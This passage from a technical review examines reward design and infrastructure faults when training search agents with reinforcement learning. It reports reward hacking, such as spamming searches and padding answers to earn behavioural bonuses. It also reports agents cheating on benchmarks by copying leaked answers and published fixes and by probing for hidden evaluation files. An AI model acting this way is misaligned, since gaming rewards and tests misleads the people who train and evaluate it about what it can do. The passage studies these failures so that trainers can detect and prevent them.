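where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. With four tools used equally, H is 1. If one tool gets 97 per cent of the calls and the others get 1 per cent each, H is about 0.12. The measure fell during training with *DeepResearcher*. That alone is weak evidence of hacking, because a policy that has found the best tool for its questions should also concentrate on it.

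The other symptom is more direct evidence, but not every trained search model shows it. When Cheng and colleagues altered the crucial fact in the retrieved text, the *Search-R1* model they tested nearly always changed its answer.

Ma and colleagues try to make the policy show that it used its search results. Each result gets an identifier. After each search, the policy must declare whether the results helped and, if they did, cite the ones it used. A step earns +1 if the declaration is well formed and consistent and the cited identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise. The citation reward is the average of these scores, or 0 if the policy answers without using a tool.

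By itself, this reward would also be easy to exploit. A policy could search once, label the results unhelpful, cite nothing and still receive the full +1, much like the tool-use bonus in *R1-Searcher*. Ma and colleagues therefore add a test in which the software degrades the cited evidence and checks whether the policy becomes less likely to call it helpful. Another reward checks the final answer against the evidence, and the weight shifts towards correctness as training proceeds.

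A model that judges behaviour can be fooled in a similar way. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives the example of a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting a program. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The researchers added automatic checks for such empty routines, and these checks score a step either −1 or 0. Because the checks never add reward, the policy can't gain from them by faking some other behaviour.

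### Verma's five-part reward

Trainers can also reward several signs of good searching alongside the answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes what happened when a 4-billion-parameter search agent trained on such a reward. The agent searched a local copy of Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

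| Part | How the software computes it | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | F1 between the answer and the key | adds |
| Grounding | overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | adds |
| Cost | number of searches or turns | subtracts |
| Redundancy | similarity between queries | subtracts |
| Invalid actions | malformed search calls | subtracts |

At update 500, the agent answered 26.8 per cent of held-out questions exactly right. By update 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Around update 1,302, the run collapsed, with outputs so long that the software cut them off. Verma then doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again around update 1,416.

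Verma attributes this to the reward being a sum of independent parts, which let the agent earn the behavioural ones without being right. At update 1,000 the agent was making only about one query per question, although the text describes it as busy, and 88 per cent of its answers, or of their content, counted as grounded. This pattern fits the reward well, because a single search keeps the cost and redundancy penalties low, and an answer made of words from the passages scores well on grounding even if it is wrong.

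These results come from one author's small runs on one or a few graphics processors, and the measurements were noisy. Verma first chose between checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, so each dataset's score is uncertain by roughly 16 percentage points either way. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of a later version of the agent gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma has not found out why. That gap is slightly larger than the 6.9-point fall attributed to reward hacking. The fall is still informative if both checkpoints were given the same test, but its exact size is unreliable.

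The turn limit, not the reward, caused some of the agent's apparent failures to search. The agent ran out of turns on questions that needed several searches, so a search bonus would have rewarded searches that the software didn't allow. Raising the limit to four turns increased accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points, more than any change to the reward did.

### Searching without end

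Verma also trained the agent with a reward for correctness alone, leaving out the four behavioural parts. The agent began sending many nearly identical queries to the search tool without answering any better, and Verma stopped the run at about update 600. An extra search occasionally helps and rarely lowers an F1 reward, so that reward does little to discourage repeated searching.

This doesn't happen every time. The F1-trained model of Jayadas and colleagues cut its searches by about half, and an earlier correctness-only run of Verma's climbed until about update 2,000 before levelling off. Verma's experiment also removed all four behavioural parts at once, so it can't show which of them had been preventing the spam. The runs meant to answer that question are unfinished:

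- The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about update 618.
- Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about update 250.
- The run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

Verma argues that the cost penalty prevents spam, which is plausible, but the run that would test this most directly stopped earliest.

A chemistry experiment isolates the effect more cleanly, though it involves specialised tools rather than web search. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with a known chain of correct tool calls. One version of the reward counts how many of the correct calls the model made and does not penalise extra ones. With this reward, the model found 98 per cent of the correct tools but made an average of 18.33 calls per question, when 3.15 would have been enough. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used,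 and in 97 per cent of attempts it used up its call budget without answering.

The researchers then changed the reward to F1 over the tool calls, so that unnecessary calls lowered it. The average number of calls came within 0.1 of the correct number, and the model always finished. The earlier problem also occurs with broad queries under a recall reward, because a policy rewarded only for what it finds has no incentive to stop searching.

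### The correctness gate

Verma's solution to the failure of the five-part sum was to make the behavioural parts count only when the answer is at least partly right. If B is the weighted total of the four behavioural parts, the reward becomes

r = F1 + g · B, where g = F1 · σ(F1)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier g is the *correctness gate*. It is a fixed formula with nothing to train. The table shows its effect on a rollout whose good behaviour is worth 0.3, a value chosen for illustration:

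| F1 of the answer | Gate g | Reward with plain sum | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.30 | 1.22 |

A completely wrong answer that looks well researched earns 0.30 under the plain sum but nothing with the gate. The gate can also reverse the ranking of partly right answers. Under the plain sum, an answer with an F1 of 0.4 and good behaviour earns 0.70, more than the 0.60 for an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and no behavioural reward. With the gate, the first answer earns 0.47 and the second still earns 0.60.

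Verma's claim that the gate removes the incentive to hack holds when F1 is zero, but among good answers, a model can still gain by trading some accuracy for the behavioural reward. With the gate, an answer that has an F1 of 0.9 and good behaviour earns 1.09, while a perfect answer without the behavioural reward earns 1.00.

The experimental support for the gate is modest. Verma's comparison run with an ungated sum did worse than the gated version and declined over time, but it did not collapse as the original run had. The comparison run presumably also used Clip-Cov, a technique Verma adopted later to stop the policy's outputs from becoming too uniform. Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training but isn't what prevents collapse. A gate of constant size did even worse than the ungated sum, so whether gating helps depends on how the gate is designed.

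The agent's main results also leave the question open. Verma reports that the gated agent scored 61.1 per cent on TriviaQA and 33.3 per cent on Natural Questions, but earlier the book gives the same two figures as the result of rewriting the search tool's description, before the gate is introduced. The agent averaged 28.2 per cent over six datasets, below the 33.9 per cent Verma lists for the smaller 3-billion-parameter *Search-R1*.

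### When most answers are wrong

A gate that depends on correctness stops the policy from learning when its answers are almost never correct. Suppose eight rollouts for a hard question all have an F1 of 0. Three of them searched sensibly and found part of the evidence, and five guessed without searching. All eight get a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the difference. The plain sum would at least have given the three that searched a higher reward.

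Verma recognises the problem and suggests first training the model on demonstrations, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

The gate therefore can't replace the bonus in the first stage of *R1-Searcher*. That bonus is for policies that haven't yet learned to search, and these are likely to get most hard questions wrong, so a gate would withhold the bonus just when it was needed. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the bonus without a gate for a short time and then removing it, which left no permanent reward for pointless searches.

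### Spam on wrong answers

The gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonuses, so a wrong answer also cancels the penalties for spam. The next table shows the effect, assuming that any rollout that searches earns a grounding reward of 0.3 and that repeated searches incur a 0.4 penalty. The last column shows a possible repair that gates the grounding reward but always applies the penalties.

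| Rollout | Plain sum | Gate on everything | Gate on grounding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one search | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Right, repeated searches | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, one search | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, repeated searches | −0.10 | 0 | −0.40 |

When the gate applies to the entire reward, an attempt that ends without an answer, like those in the chemistry experiment, would earn 0, the same as a quick wrong answer. A policy that can't answer a question therefore loses nothing by searching until its budget runs out, and it gains if it happens to find the answer.

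Large penalties can also make a correct answer earn less than a wrong one. At an F1 of 1 the gate is 0.731, so a correct answer earns less than 0 if the behavioural total falls below −1.37. A wrong answer reached by the same long search earns exactly 0. The plain sum can't reverse the order, because it subtracts the same penalty from both answers. A trainer who uses the gate should therefore cap the penalties.

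The fix in the last column penalizes spam again, but it also makes searching risky on hard questions. A policy that is likely to fail can avoid the penalty by not searching, much as the *S1-VL* model avoided its tools.

*SAAS* (2026) applies its search penalty only when the answer is completely correct, so that training doesn't suppress searching before the policy has learned to do it well. If a question doesn't need search, it penalizes every search in a correct rollout. If the question does need search, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct rollout for that question. For example, if three correct rollouts used two, three and six searches, the first gets no penalty and the last is penalized for four searches. When the need for search is unclear, there is no penalty. The minimum can be too low, because a rollout that guessed correctly after one search would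 make necessary searches in the others look redundant.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead has a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question. Unnecessary calls lower the reward by 0.5 and necessary ones add nothing, so the policy can't raise its reward just by calling tools. The judge considers the purpose of the call as well as its wording. For example, it would reject a web search for a mathematics problem even if the query was well written. The same rule should also exclude using a browser for simple arithmetic, although the paper did not study OpenAI's case.

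Other systems reward different behaviour. In their survey, Lin and colleagues describe *ReZero*, which rewards a model for trying again after a failed search, and *R1-Searcher++*, which favours the correct rollout with the fewest searches. A trainer could reasonably want either, depending on whether the model gives up too early or searches too much.

### Padding a correct answer

Even when a bonus requires a correct answer, the policy can still earn more by adding searches it doesn't need. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains an agent for a keyword search engine, which may need several differently worded queries to find a page. Its bonus is

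bonus = min(0.005 · N, 0.15) · A

where N is the number of tool calls and A is the reward for accuracy, which is 0.9 for a fully correct answer. A wrong answer gets no bonus, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls. Separate penalties cover malformed and repetitive rollouts.

A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 0.990 after 20. The difference of 0.045 is small next to the 0.9 for being right, but the standard GRPO formula can magnify it because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. If all eight rollouts are fully correct but half used 10 calls and half used 20, the longer ones get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. The resulting updates are comparable in size to those for right and wrong answers in a mixed group, but they push only towards more searching.

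This happens more often on questions that are easier for the policy, because more groups contain only correct answers. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be about +0.02 and −0.02. The influence of a small search bonus therefore depends on how the algorithm scales rewards and how often all the answers in a group are equally good, as well as on the bonus's size.

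## When the search service fails or changes

A fault in the search service can change a reward by much more than *LexiHorizon*'s small search bonus does. A single timeout can give a correct rollout the same reward as a wrong one.

### Six kinds of fault

The damage depends on the job that search does in the training loop.

| Fault | What the software receives | Search supplies text to read | Search supplies the score |
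|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | nothing before the deadline | rollout may end without an answer | no score, which software may record as 0 |
| Rate limit | a refusal, because of too many requests | same as a timeout, mostly at busy moments | same as a timeout |
| Empty result | a valid list with nothing in it | policy guesses or rewords its query | recall of 0, or unsupported claims |
| Blocked page | a robot check instead of the page | policy reads useless text | no evidence for the claim |
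| Altered ranking | normal results, but different ones | question gets easier or harder | same query earns a different reward |
| Withdrawn service | errors, then whatever replaces it | training stops or changes engine | reward measures something else |

Timeouts and refusals are easy to detect. An empty result list is harder to interpret, because it may be the correct response to a bad query. If the service changes how it ranks results, it produces no error.

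Search faults can lower a reward or raise it. Under the precision term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, an answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, earns 8/11, or 0.73. If the searches for three of the supported claims time out, it earns 5/11, or 0.45. A test that looks only for contradictions gives a false answer the full reward when no page arrives, because nothing contradicts it. Chen, Asai and colleagues avoided this by storing their pages before training.

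Checking the evidence for one answer takes many search calls, so even rare faults affect many scores. Li and colleagues measured an average of 33 searches per answer for VeriScore. With that many searches, a failure rate of 2 per cent per call would affect about 49 per cent of answers.

### One timeout in a group of eight

In the earlier group of eight rollouts with three correct answers, wrongly scoring a correct rollout as 0 changed its advantage from +1.29 to −0.58. The same thing happens if a rollout has found all its other evidence, its last search times out, and the software scores the rollout 0. Training then discourages every good query in that rollout.

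If the timeout had hit a rollout with a wrong answer, the reward would have been 0 anyway. Scoring faults as zero therefore lowers rewards only for rollouts that would have succeeded, and no errors in the other direction offset this.

A complete outage does less harm than a partial one. If search fails for all eight rollouts, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it fails for seven and the eighth answers correctly, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, although some of them may have searched just as well.

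### A bias towards fewer searches

Random faults affect some ways of searching more than others, so they can do more than slow training down. A rollout with more calls has more chances to fail. If each call fails independently with probability q and any failure ends the rollout, a rollout with n calls finishes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 2 per cent, a rollout of 5 calls finishes 90 per cent of the time and one of 20 calls finishes 67 per cent of the time.

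Suppose a policy can answer a type of question with a 5-call strategy that succeeds 50 per cent of the time or a 20-call strategy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, as long as the service works. With faults scored as zero, the average rewards are:

| Failures per call | 5 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.04% | 0.499 | 0.595 |
| 1% | 0.475 | 0.491 |
| 2% | 0.452 | 0.401 |

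The better strategy earns less reward than the alternative once the failure rate passes about 1.2 per cent. Training then teaches the policy to search less, much as the policy of Jin and colleagues stopped searching when its engine returned random passages. The bias is worst for questions that need many linked facts, because they need the most searches.

### Retries, backups and shared results

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a research agent with 30.5 billion parameters, partly on the live web. The team warns that slow, failed and inconsistent responses make it nearly impossible to tell a weak policy from an unstable service. The team's software sends every tool call through a central layer, which limits the request rate, stores results, retries after timeouts and switches to a backup search API when the main one fails.

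Retrying works well when failures are independent. One retry then cuts a 2 per cent failure rate to 0.04 per cent, and the table again shows the 20-call strategy well ahead. During an outage, however, the second request will probably fail too. If half of all retries fail, the failure rate drops only to 1 per cent and the two strategies are nearly equal.

Retries also take time. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate a web browser on live sites. Its settings allow 45 seconds for each attempt at a browser step, two retries, and 600 seconds for the whole rollout. Four steps that timed out on every attempt would take 540 of those 600 seconds. Retrying can also make rate limiting worse, so it helps to limit the request rate in advance, as the Tongyi system does.

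A backup service keeps training running, but its index and ranking are different. The Tongyi team describes its tool layer as a deterministic interface, but it isn't deterministic if switching engines changes the results. If the switch happens partway through a group, GRPO treats reward differences caused by the engines as if the policy had caused them. Restarting the whole group on the backup would avoid this but discard finished searches.

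Rollouts in a group can also share search results. In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the live web for text and images. When two rollouts in a group send the same query to the same tool, the second receives the stored result of the first. This happened for 18 to 22 per cent of calls, and the rest still went to the live service at different times. Changing one word of a query is enough to miss the stored result. If the stored result is bad, every rollout that sends the query receives it, which keeps the comparison fair but may make the question useless for training.

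Yin and colleagues also let the policy continue after a failed call. The tool returns a short notice naming the type of failure, and the software ends the rollout only after three consecutive rounds of errors. If 2 per cent of calls failed independently, this rule would end about one 20-call rollout in 7,000, compared with one in three if a single failure ended the rollout. The policy still wastes turns on failed calls and may fall back on its memory.

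Some evidence suggests that such notices help. The browser used by Yang, Wu and colleagues returns a line of text after each action, including any error. When they trained without this text, the success rate fell by 5.2, 8.0 and 6.6 percentage points on three sets of web tasks. The text also describes ordinary events, such as a page opening or a scroll reaching the bottom, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the error notices.

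### Leaving failed rollouts out of the update

Retries don't fix every fault, so the training software needs a rule for handling the rollouts that are still affected. In *OpenWebRL*, the software can mark a rollout as unreliable if an infrastructure failure spoils it or the judge model times out. It then sets the loss mask to zero for the whole rollout, so none of its tokens affect the update.

It also matters whether the failed rollout still counts in the group's average. The table shows the earlier group of eight, but with one of the three correct rollouts now failing because of a timeout.

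| Treatment | Lost rollout | Other correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Scored 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Scored 0, then masked | no effect | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Removed before averaging | no effect | +1.58 | −0.63 |

Masking a lost rollout keeps the model from being penalized for it, but the rollout's false zero still distorts the advantages of the other rollouts in the group unless the trainer removes it before computing the average reward. Even then, the advantages differ from what they would have been without the fault, because the group has lost one of its correct answers.

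Yang, Wu and colleagues also discard any group of five rollouts whose rewards are all equal. They note that this removes groups dominated by environment failures. The filter doesn't remove groups affected by a partial outage, which leaves the rewards unequal.

The scoring in *ModalSearcher* is harder to justify. With well-formed tool calls, a correct answer earns 1.0 and a wrong one earns 0.1. A rollout that fails because the policy repeatedly makes malformed calls also earns 0.1, but one that ends because the tools are unstable earns 0. The policy therefore gets a lower reward when the service fails than when its own calls cause the failure. The trainer keeps both kinds of failed rollout in the group when it computes advantages.

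Yin and colleagues use RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of six with two correct answers, three wrong ones and one tool failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −0.46 and the wrong ones get −0.34. If the other five are all wrong, the failed rollout gets −0.10 and the wrong ones get +0.02, so the only training signal from that question comes from the tool failure. Those last two values are small, but standard GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, would make them −2.24 and +0.45. Anyone who reuses this scoring should therefore check which algorithm they will use it with.

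Leaving out rollouts with failed searches restores the correct ranking of the two strategies, since the remaining rollouts succeed 50 and 60 per cent of the time. But at a failure rate of 2 per cent per call, the trainer discards a third of the 20-call rollouts and a tenth of the 5-call ones, so the model loses practice, especially on questions that need many searches. Restarting each failed rollout would correct this, but a 20-call rollout would then need 1.5 attempts on average.

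### Failures that the policy causes

Excluding failures from the update is safe only if the policy can't cause them. A policy can cause a timeout with an enormous query, use up a quota by repeating searches, or keep opening sites that block robots. In one *DeepRetrieval* run, repetitive queries made a round of testing take about ten times as long. If these failures are excluded, the policy can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by causing a failure.

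The policy doesn't need to plan this. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability c, answers wrongly with probability w and triggers a failure with probability f. If the trainer removes failures before averaging, a small gradient step changes f, on average, in proportion to

f · c · w · (w − c) / (c + w)

This calculation treats the whole rollout as a single choice between answering correctly, answering incorrectly and failing. The expression is positive, meaning that failing becomes more likely, whenever wrong answers are more common than right ones. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and part of the probability they lose goes to failing, even though failing never earned a reward. On easy questions, where right answers are more common, failing becomes rarer. An exemption is therefore most dangerous on hard questions.

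The Tongyi team deliberately leaves some failures of this kind out of training, such as rollouts that reach the length limit without an answer. In preliminary experiments, training on all unsuccessful rollouts made the process less stable and could make the policy collapse after a long run. A slow or unhelpful search engine can contribute to an overlong rollout, but the policy controls how much it writes and when it stops. Leaving these rollouts out therefore removes any penalty for running over the limit on a question the policy would get wrong anyway.

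Yin and colleagues describe no such exemption for rollouts that reach their turn limit. The share of rollouts reaching the limit peaked at nearly 20 per cent early in training and then fell, as did the number of repeated searches. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the fall to the scoring rule, but the result shows that a policy can learn to finish when unfinished rollouts count.

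*OpenWebRL* penalizes repeated format errors most severely, giving them a reward of −1 compared with 0 for a wrong answer, so the policy can't gain by producing unusable actions on a hard task.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Finding the cause of a low reward starts with recording why each rollout ended. Yang, Wu and colleagues use separate labels for finished tasks, exhausted steps, length limits, format errors, browser errors, failures of the browser's isolated container, and failures to start. They also log response times, memory use and request counts, so that someone can later check whether a low reward came from the policy or the network. The software can blacklist sites that repeatedly can't be reached, but the policy then gets no practice with unreliable sites, which it may encounter after training.

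An error's label records where the error appeared, which may not be where it began. A timeout, for example, may come from an overloaded server or from a query with thousands of terms. To tell which, a trainer can send a simple control query through the same connection at the same time. If the control also fails, the service is probably the cause. If it succeeds, the trainer can resend the failed query later, on its own. A second failure suggests that the query is the cause.

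If the policy's calls fail more often as training goes on while the control queries fail at a steady rate, the policy has changed in a way that causes failures. The change may only be that it visits more difficult sites.

Rate-limit errors are the hardest failures to attribute, because rollouts often share a quota. *ModalSearcher* allowed 768 tool calls at once, and one rollout's repeated searches could use up capacity that another needed. Giving each rollout its own quota would show which one caused the error. The same system's three-round rule also makes attribution difficult when two service errors are followed by a malformed call, because the failures have different causes.

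When the cause of a failure stays unclear, scoring the rollout as an ordinary failure is usually safer than exempting it, provided that retries have already made service faults rare. Wrongly scoring a few rollouts as zero adds noise and a slight bias against long searches. But if failures that the policy can cause are exempt, it may learn to exploit the exemption more with every update.

### Services that change or disappear

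Changes in ranking produce no error message, so a trainer can detect them only by repeating measurements. Yin and colleagues tested their finished model five times on each of four question sets. On VisBrowse, a set of image-search questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. When the judge model graded one fixed set of answers five times, the standard deviation was 0.6 points. Most of the variation therefore came from the rollouts, but the test doesn't separate the model's random choices from changes in the search results.

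Sometimes a provider shuts down the whole service. Microsoft announced on 12 May 2025 that it would retire its Bing Search APIs on 11 August, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). The article's headline said the alternative would cost 40 to 483 per cent more. In *Bing Search API retirement*, Microsoft told customers that it would shut down existing installations completely and suggested moving to Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies current web data to AI agents on Microsoft's Azure platform while a language model writes a response.

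Three months is long enough to finish most training runs, but nobody can now repeat an experiment on the old service. The suggested replacement may also be unsuitable for some rewards. An outcome reward only needs the search to give the policy useful text, but recall or NDCG requires the ordered list of documents that the engine returned. If a second model processes the engine's results before the reward is computed, the reward depends on that model too.

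Access to Google's results is less settled. SerpApi collects those results with automated queries and sells them through an API. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google accuses the company of disguising its crawlers to get round security measures and reselling content that Google licenses from others. PPC Land's *Google sues SerpApi over search scraping in copyright lawsuit* reports that Google sought $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. In its amended complaint, Google estimated that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of artificial requests a day, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*. At that volume, damages could far exceed SerpApi's revenue.

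So far the court has sided with SerpApi. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed every claim, finding that Google's anti-bot system doesn't protect copyrighted work in the way the act requires. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the judge also dismissed the amended complaint and gave Google until 30 November 2026 to amend it again. The ruling concerned what Google had failed to allege and did not declare scraping lawful.

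A favourable judgment wouldn't guarantee a working service either. Schwartz notes that Google also seems to be stopping many scrapers by other means. A successful technical block would stop a trainer's search calls from returning results, just as a court order would.

Customers of a search service can also face legal risk. In a separate case, the discussion site Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that both had circumvented Google's protection. Perplexity could count as a direct participant because it set the parameters and ran the queries itself. The court let claims proceed but did not find either company liable. A laboratory that sends millions of training queries through such a service also chooses the queries, so it may also be exposed.

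The model that judges answers may also be an outside service. A typical *OpenWebRL* run made 43,200 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, costing about $545. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1. The agent trained with the smaller judge averaged 68.3 per cent success on three benchmarks, compared with 68.4 per cent for the agent trained with GPT-4.1. A trainer who has a copy of the judge doesn't depend on the supplier to keep the old version available.

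### Answer keys that go out of date

A stored answer key can become outdated as the web changes. Suppose a key from 2023 names a company's chief executive, who left in 2025. Four of eight rollouts search, find the successor and receive a reward of 0. The other four give the old name from memory and receive 1. The advantages are −1 for the rollouts that searched and +1 for those that didn't, so training pushes the policy to favor answers from memory over search results. The search service worked correctly, so the log shows no error. Unlike random timeouts, this mistake recurs every time the question is used.

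A frozen corpus mostly avoids the problem, because its facts don't change. The Tongyi team built an offline environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia and wrote questions for it. On the live web, somebody has to maintain the questions. WebVoyager, a test for browser agents released in January 2024, began with 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. The developers of another agent, FARA, later removed the tasks that had become impossible, about 7.5 per cent, and updated others that contained outdated information, leaving 595. Yang, Wu and colleagues, who used the shorter list, caution that changes to the sites may affect comparisons with older published results.

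Impossible tasks do little damage in training, because every rollout fails and gets the same reward. Questions with outdated answer keys do more damage, and some common filters keep them. The Tongyi system starts with questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, then replaces those that become too easy. Such a filter would keep the question about the chief executive, because four of its rollouts were marked right and four wrong.

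Adding a date to the question keeps the key correct, although a live engine may be worse at finding old facts. Trainers can also prefer facts that don't change, such as birthplaces, but the model then gets little practice with current events, one of the main reasons for searching the live web. It takes less work to look for questions where most of the rollouts that searched agree on an answer that doesn't match the key, and have a person review them. Replacing the key automatically would be risky, because training would then reward any mistake that the rollouts shared.

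## When the web holds the answers or false evidence

An outdated answer key penalizes a policy for finding the correct answer. Even a search engine that works perfectly can cause the opposite problem by leading the policy to a copy of the answer key. It can also give a verifier a false page to check claims against.

### Finding the answer key

Researchers publish question sets so that others can repeat their tests. Copies spread to data-hosting sites, exam-preparation sites and forums, and search engines index them. A policy that searches for a distinctive phrase from a question may find the question and its answer.

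Trainers want the policy to find facts on the web, so a page can contain the answer without being a leak. If a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director, a biography of the director is legitimate evidence. A page that prints the question beside its answer is a leak, because the policy can skip working out who the director was, and no such page will exist for the next user's question.

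Under an outcome reward, a copied answer gets the same reward as a researched one. This matters most on hard questions. Suppose the policy never solves a certain question without help, but one rollout in 50 finds a leaked answer. About 15 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one of these rollouts. If there is exactly one, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. In groups with no leak, every rollout gets zero reward and therefore zero advantage, so everything the policy learns from this question comes from leaks.

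OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes related behaviour in a training run. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced these habits.

### How often agents find leaked answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents visited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while answering questions from three well-known benchmarks. For about 3 per cent of questions, the agents found the benchmark's dataset there, including the answers. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15 per cent.

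In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely. They recorded when a result's address pointed to a benchmark or question bank, when a page repeated the question's wording, and when such a page also gave the answer. Most of their tests used Alibaba's Tongyi agent on medical questions. The table shows the share of questions for which the agent found a leaked answer, and its accuracy with and without web search.

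| Question set | Questions | Leaked answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

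Leaks explain only part of the benefit of searching. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points even though fewer than 1 per cent of questions had a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95 per cent of the leaked questions right, but leaving them out lowered its accuracy from 87.3 to 84.9 per cent.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4 per cent, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between accuracy on all 149 questions and the 20.8 per cent accuracy on questions where no suspicious web address appeared. But a suspicious address is weak evidence of cheating, and on two of the six sets the agent did worse on questions where one appeared. The automatic detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, and accuracy without those three is 23.3 per cent. The true number of leaks may be somewhat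 higher, because the detector found 83 per cent of the leaks that people identified on Medbullets.

Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks could have raised it only slightly. In training, questions this easy would mostly produce groups of answers with tied rewards and do little harm.

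Restricting the agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Another commercial agent, Valyu, appears to search curated sources such as PubMed. It found no leaked answers for MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed articles. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the policy is being trained to do. If it is learning to find medical papers, locating the source article may be the right behaviour.

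### Unearned passes

Leaked answers also affect tests of programming and other computer work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts on five such benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent didn't show the ability the test was meant to measure. An unearned pass is also a *violation* if the record shows that the agent knowingly chose to use a concrete way of cheating that was connected to the grade.

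In some violations, the agent copied a published solution from a public website or from the project's version history, which stores earlier and sometimes later changes to the code. In another, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the answer, and the agent adjusted its calculation until the output matched them. Other agents passed without earning it because the grading was weak. One said that a page confirmed its answer, and the grader passed it even though the text the agent had fetched contained no such information.

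The highest rates were on SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to make changes to real software projects:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt on it cheated, so the share of individual attempts that cheated may be lower. The rate fell sharply in the newest models, mainly because they read the solution in the version history less often. A model that stops cheating may fail the task and drop out of the comparison, but this explains little of the fall, since Fable 5 still had a rate of 67 per cent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the version history and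 the network differed between the test runs.

In these cases the solution was often already inside the test environment. An audit by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, suggests that agents with web access more often look online. According to Luo and colleagues, the audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix in 57 per cent of 731 attempts and searched the version history in 9 per cent.

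Models also try to cheat outside coding tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. These are all test results, but a benchmark score that checks only the outcome works just like an outcome reward. Using it in training would reinforce the cheating.

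### Blocklists, date limits and new questions

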